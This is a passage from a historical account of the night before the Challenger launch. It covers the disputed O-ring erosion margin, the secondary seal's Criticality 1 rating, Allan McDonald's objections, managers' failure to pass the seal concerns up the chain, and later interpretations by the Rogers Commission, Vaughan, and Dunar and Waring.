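Kilminster told the Commission that the erosion margin was the only data discussed in the caucus that Thiokol had not already discussed during the teleconference. The company had the results before the call.

The figure came from tests in which Thiokol's staff cut material out of O-rings and checked whether they still sealed under pressure. A ring sealed with a cut 0.125 inches deep, a little under half its thickness of 0.280 inches. The worst erosion on 51-C was 0.038 inches, and

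0.125 / 0.038 ≈ 3.3.

The arithmetic is correct, but the margin was less certain than it looked. The test rings were only ten inches across. Boisjoly recalled that some rings with slightly deeper cuts failed while others sealed with cuts of about 0.145 inches, so the tests did not show a single depth at which rings began to fail. He also said that the second shuttle flight had produced deeper erosion than 51-C, which makes the margin over the worst recorded erosion smaller.

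Thiokol had a good reason to expect erosion to stay limited in a ring that had already sealed, because gas coming through a hole in the putty would stop flowing once it had filled the small space in front of the ring. Engineers had run 27 tests with jets of hot gas and built a mathematical model that matched the results to within about 12 percent. Boisjoly trusted this work but objected that it covered only jets striking a sealed ring. None of the 27 tests had any blow-by.

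"Erosion was not the issue," he told the Commission. He was still worried about whether the ring would seal before it eroded too far. The depth of erosion depends on how fast the gas removes rubber and for how long. If a ring at 29 degrees took four times as long to seal as the worst ring on 51-C, and eroded at the same average rate, it would lose 0.152 inches, more than any cut ring in Boisjoly's account had tolerated. Nobody knew whether the delay would be that long. When Ride asked how Thiokol had worked out the effect of the cold on timing and erosion, Kilminster said it had done so "only on a subjective basis".

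Even a ring with no erosion could fail if it did not reach the gap in time. The cut-ring tests could not rule this out, because the metal in the test rig did not move the way a real joint does.

A ring in a nozzle joint on Flight 51-B had never seated, and gas had burned completely through it in three places. Thiokol blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure, which could have let the putty hide a bad seal, and it had since doubled the pressure. Mason thought this had dealt with the problem, and said nobody raised the incident in the caucus. The cause may well have been something other than cold, but the incident showed that once a ring failed to seat, the damage could go far beyond three times the erosion on 51-C.

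### Counting on the secondary ring

The managers also counted on the secondary ring for protection. Kilminster wrote in his fax that it would seat if the primary ring did not, but the joint's Criticality 1 rating meant that the managers were not supposed to rely on it.

Ride asked Mason about this conflict. He replied that the rating reflected the loss of the backup after the motor came up to pressure, and that the secondary ring still worked for about the first 160 milliseconds. The managers had considered how the joint behaved rather than its formal rating, which nobody mentioned on the call or in the caucus. Mason did not defend this on procedural grounds.

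Hardy read the rating the same way. He pointed the Commission to the rating's explanatory note, which attributed the possible loss of the secondary seal to joint rotation "after motor pressurization". Walker answered that the note explained why a leak past the primary ring was so dangerous, but that it made no exception for the first moments of ignition.

Mason and Hardy's reading applied only if the primary ring failed early. The engineers feared a later failure, when even Mason accepted that the secondary ring was doubtful. The fax stated that pressure would reach the secondary ring before the metal rotated, but this assumed that any failure would come early, which the engineers had questioned.

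Ride also objected to who was making the decision. Top NASA officials had to review and sign for every Criticality 1 part. If people further down could decide the night before a launch that such a part had a backup after all, those officials would be accepting a risk they did not know about. Mulloy conceded to Armstrong that, given the rubber test results, Challenger's secondary ring might not have worked once the joint had rotated. Robert Hotz, another commissioner, then asked him whether the joint was Criticality 1 that night or 1R, meaning that it had a backup. Mulloy answered, "It was 1R, sir."

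## Why did the objections not stop the launch?

After Kilminster recommended launch, nobody repeated the objections during the teleconference. Allan McDonald repeated them in Florida after it ended, but the three Marshall managers who heard him did not pass them to the officials who could have cancelled the launch.

### McDonald's comment on the secondary ring

Just before the caucus, McDonald broke in with a comment that the participants later remembered differently. He told the Rogers Commission he had said that low temperatures were "in the direction of badness for both O-rings", because cold slowed both. He said the effect would be much worse for the primary ring, because the leak check had pushed it to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary ring to the right side. He wanted the people in Utah to consider this before they named the lowest acceptable temperature.

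Mulloy and Hardy testified to the Rogers Commission that they took McDonald's comment about the secondary ring as support for launching. Mulloy remembered McDonald endorsing Hardy's argument that the ring would seal during any blow-by, but did not think McDonald was recommending launch. Hardy called the comment a "somewhat positive statement of supporting rationale" and said any other interpretation was "a case of convenience of memory", but withdrew the second remark when Rogers objected. Mason remembered McDonald saying that he too was concerned about the cold, and that the position of the secondary ring deserved consideration.

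McDonald described the point about the secondary ring as a "good news-bad news comment". The ring was in the right place, as it would be at any temperature, but the cold would slow both rings. He said the point would have supported a launch only if calculations showed that the cold did not affect their timing, and Thiokol had no such calculations.

McDonald's version is probably closer to what he said. It matches the notes he signed on February 13, twelve days before his public testimony, and Mason also remembered him mentioning the cold. But Mulloy and Hardy had some reason to hear his remark as they did. McDonald was repeating part of Hardy's argument just as Thiokol was deciding whether to give way. He had not told anyone that the launch should wait, and he later told Rogers, "I never said I was opposed to the launch."

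### Qualified to 40 degrees

During the caucus, McDonald and Mulloy argued about whether the motor's 40-degree limit covered every part or only the propellant. McDonald also doubted that anyone had shown the O-rings would work even at 40 degrees.

Mulloy was right that the specification referred to the propellant. McDonald confirmed this after the accident and told Armstrong he thought the wording might be an oversight. The motor lost performance when its propellant was colder than the specified minimum. Thiokol had also analyzed how motors would withstand sub-zero weather, but only during storage and transport from Utah to Florida. The company bought O-rings rated to minus 30 degrees, but McDonald had never seen an analysis showing that they would seal this joint at that temperature.

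Mulloy told Ride that the motor also had to meet a shuttle-wide specification, which required it to operate in air as cold as 31 degrees. When she asked whether the test program had accounted for this, he listed tests, many of them at room temperature. The coldest test he knew of that included both the putty and the O-rings was a motor firing at about 40 degrees. Whichever way NASA read the 40-degree propellant limit, it had little evidence that the whole joint would work at 29.

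Mulloy also saw no logic in McDonald's suggestion that they at least get the joint to 40 degrees. He said that if the engineers' data showed danger below 53, the data could not justify launching at 40. Rogers replied that 40 was "more logical than 30."

McDonald expected the caucus to end with a new limit of 40 degrees. While he waited, he suggested launching in the late afternoon, when he understood the temperature would be 48 to 50 degrees. NASA had originally scheduled the flight for 3:45 p.m. The others told him that managers had already rejected an afternoon launch because of weather or visibility at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

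### The refusal to sign

When Kilminster came back and recommended launching, Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald assumed that, as Thiokol's senior representative at the Cape, he would have to sign it. He told Mulloy he would not sign, and that the document would have to come from Utah. Kilminster said he would send it that night.

At the hearing, McDonald corrected press reports that his supervisor had overruled him: "I chose not to sign that. He didn't overrule me." He had said since the afternoon that the decision belonged to the engineers who understood the problem best. He recognized nothing new in Kilminster's reasons, but he thought the engineers in Utah might have reworked their data and become satisfied. His refusal to sign therefore showed his doubts but did not block the company's recommendation.

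Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that one would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all flight readiness documents. McDonald's account is compatible with this, since he described refusing to sign before anyone had asked him. The two men disagreed, however, about whether a signature was routine. McDonald said that Thiokol had dealt orally with issues that arose after the formal reviews, while Mulloy said that NASA required a signature at every level.

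McDonald kept arguing while they waited for the fax. According to his *Notes from January 27, 1986* (1986), he told the NASA managers that if anything happened, he would not want to be the one to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched below the qualified temperature, but nobody in the room responded.

He then said that if he were the launch director he would cancel, for three reasons:

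- The cold might keep the O-rings from sealing.
- The ships that recovered the boosters were fighting 30-foot seas and heading for shore, so NASA would probably lose the parachutes and might put the boosters at risk.
- Ice on the launch pad might create debris or change how sound waves affected the shuttle.

McDonald recalled the others telling him that these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on as advisory. He may have weakened his case by raising the ships and the ice as well as the seals. NASA already had people watching both, so Mulloy and Reinartz could report those concerns without reopening the argument about the seals.

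Mulloy's own account confirms that McDonald raised the ice and the ships in case the cold was "not sufficient cause" to wait. Rogers later asked Mulloy why he had failed to convince any of Thiokol's engineers, and Mulloy said he "was not aware that they were not convinced". That answer is hard to accept in full. Mulloy may not have known what the engineers in Utah thought, but the night before the launch he had listened to McDonald, the director of Thiokol's motor project, argue for a delay.

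### No one disagreed

Before the call ended, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's recommendation. Hardy and Mulloy both remembered that no one spoke. In a statement to the Rogers Commission, Reinartz pointed out that McDonald, the senior Thiokol representative sitting with him, had made no comment. McDonald gave his three reasons for not launching only after the line had closed, when the people in Utah and Huntsville could no longer hear him.

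Boisjoly disagreed with parts of what Kilminster read out, but he accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. He told the Commission that he left the room "feeling badly defeated".

Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer who specialized in solid-fuel propulsion, had also expressed concern about the O-rings to his supervisor, John McCarty, and to the booster's chief engineer, Jim Smith. McCarty later said that he had taken this into account when he advised Hardy. Hardy testified that he did not learn of Powers's concern until after the accident.

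Rogers asked Hardy what he would have done if Kilminster had told him that only the managers supported the launch and all the engineers still opposed it. "I would not have accepted it," Hardy said. Lucas, the director of Marshall, said he would have objected as well. Mulloy at first declined to speculate, then said he would have asked Kilminster and Hardy to justify their positions.

These answers came after seven people had died, so they are weak evidence of what the men would have done that night. Hardy had heard the engineers argue against the launch earlier that evening and could easily have asked whether they had changed their minds, but he did not. "We don't cut the contractor up into departments," he said, explaining that NASA did not usually ask for a vote count when a senior contractor official gave the company's position.

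That is a reasonable way to run most technical reviews, because a company has to settle disagreements among its own experts, but this review was unusual. Mulloy could not remember another time a contractor had recommended against launching and then changed its mind after he challenged it. Reinartz also asked an open question, so engineers who still objected had to contradict their own vice presidents in front of the customer.

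### The call about the parachutes

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy, Reinartz and Cecil Houston called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Level II. They told him that the recovery ships would be about 40 miles from the boosters' landing area at launch time. NASA would probably lose the parachutes and the boosters' nose sections, worth about $1 million. Aldrich asked whether the program could afford this, and Mulloy said it could. They also spoke briefly about the ice.

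McDonald came back from the fax machine partway through the call with Aldrich. He heard nothing about the O-rings and wrongly assumed that the others had already discussed them. Mulloy confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he did not tell Aldrich about the discussion with Thiokol.

Mulloy explained that the O-ring question was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". No launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the joint, so the cold did not violate one, and no waiver was needed. The sea conditions, which threatened the parachutes, did fall outside the criteria, and although that limit was only advisory, the rules required him to discuss it with Aldrich. They did not require him to report a dispute over a seal whose failure could kill the crew.

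Reinartz could have told Aldrich anyway. His deputy, Lovingood, had suggested hours earlier that he warn Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to was his. The Los Angeles Times, in *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, later quoted his defense that "everything cannot go to the top of an organization". That is true, but on the afternoon of January 27 the Mission Management Team had asked its members to call if any problems arose with the cold. Donald Kutyna, the Air Force general on the Commission, told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

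Mulloy replied that he had informed people above him: Reinartz, who was on the call, and Lucas, whom he told at about 5:00 a.m. But Lucas was not in the chain that approved launches. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting for 53 degrees, and he saw Kilminster's fax. He considered the matter settled and did not mention it when he spoke to Aldrich and Moore before the flight. The Mission Management Team met again at about 9:00 a.m. and discussed the ice, but the Commission found no sign that the team discussed the O-rings.

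Rogers later asked Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected. All four said no. Thomas said that if they had had the information about the seals, they would not have launched below 53 degrees. Hindsight may have made him more certain, but if they had been told, Aldrich could at least have questioned Thiokol's engineers himself.

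David Acheson, a lawyer on the Commission, asked McDonald whether he had considered going to Moore, Aldrich or Lucas. McDonald said he had been "absolutely positive" that they already knew, because concerns normally went up through the reviews. He therefore saw no reason to go to them himself.

### Customer pressure, containment or habit?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". This fits the testimony of McDonald, Boisjoly and Russell, who all felt pressure from NASA's comments. Thiokol also had a commercial reason to worry, because it was NASA's only supplier of these motors and NASA was asking other companies whether they wanted to supply them too.

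Mulloy answered that the contract gave Thiokol every reason to be careful. The company would owe a $10 million penalty if one of its motors caused a Criticality 1 failure, could lose other fees, and earned no bonus for pleasing him. This defense is weaker than it seems, because a penalty for failure does little to restrain managers who have convinced themselves that failure is unlikely. Still, the Commission had to infer the commercial motive. Lund blamed the reversed burden of proof, and Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

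The Commission also criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Its best evidence came from before the call. After the seal damage on Flight 51-B, Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich also found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, which kept it out of the log his office reviewed. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly says he believed cold had caused the heavy blow-by on Flight 51-C, and that NASA managers insisted on softening this view before higher review boards saw it.

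Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the joint's problems in August 1985, but Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, had not heard the full story. He complained that headquarters and Marshall had dealt with each other directly and bypassed his office, including on the money for new booster casings.

In its October 1986 report, the House Committee on Science and Technology disputed the Commission's emphasis on communication. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who knew enough about the joint to act but did not fix it. It also thought that the drive to fly 24 missions a year had put pressure on the whole agency. These failings and pressures explain why the shuttle was still flying with that joint in January 1986, but not why Aldrich heard about the parachutes that night and not about the seals.

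The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, in a culture where people had come to accept damage that should have alarmed them. She called this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage, analyzed it, and decided that the joint had enough margin to fly. The next damaged ring then looked normal, because they had already accepted one like it. When the engineers warned about the cold, people in the same culture expected numbers that the engineers did not have.

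Mulloy's argument on the call closely fits Vaughan's account. He told Thiokol that the condition had existed since the second shuttle flight and that NASA had accepted it. The account also helps explain why he was confident that he had no duty to call Aldrich about it. It explains less well why people in the same culture acted differently. Lund first recommended against the launch, and Lovingood advised Reinartz to warn Aldrich, which no rule stopped Reinartz from doing.

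Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring also criticized the "bad communication" explanation in *Power to Explore* (1999), a history of Marshall published by NASA. They argued that engineers and managers had discussed the joint's problems openly for years and had reported them to headquarters, but had misjudged the risk. This argument usefully corrects the idea of a cover-up, but it applies better to the years before the launch than to the night of the teleconference. Even if Aldrich had known about every eroded ring, he would not have known that the motor's builders had just advised against flying unless someone told him.

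### The cost of speaking out

McDonald told the Commission about Thiokol's original recommendation at a closed session on February 10, 1986. After he and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol took away much of their work with NASA. Rogers rebuked the company for appearing to punish them, and members of Congress threatened its contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. He retired from the company in 2001 and told his story in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen. He died in 2021.

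Boisjoly felt that Thiokol was shutting him out of the redesign, went on medical leave in 1986 and did not return. He sued the company without success, then spent years lecturing on engineering ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988. He died in 2012.

Robert Ebeling had called the engineers together on the afternoon before the launch. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said on *60 Minutes* in January 1996 that he should have done more. Twenty years later he told NPR that he still blamed himself. Hundreds of listeners wrote to comfort him, and so did George Hardy, who told him he had done what his job required and should not torture himself. Ebeling died a few weeks later.
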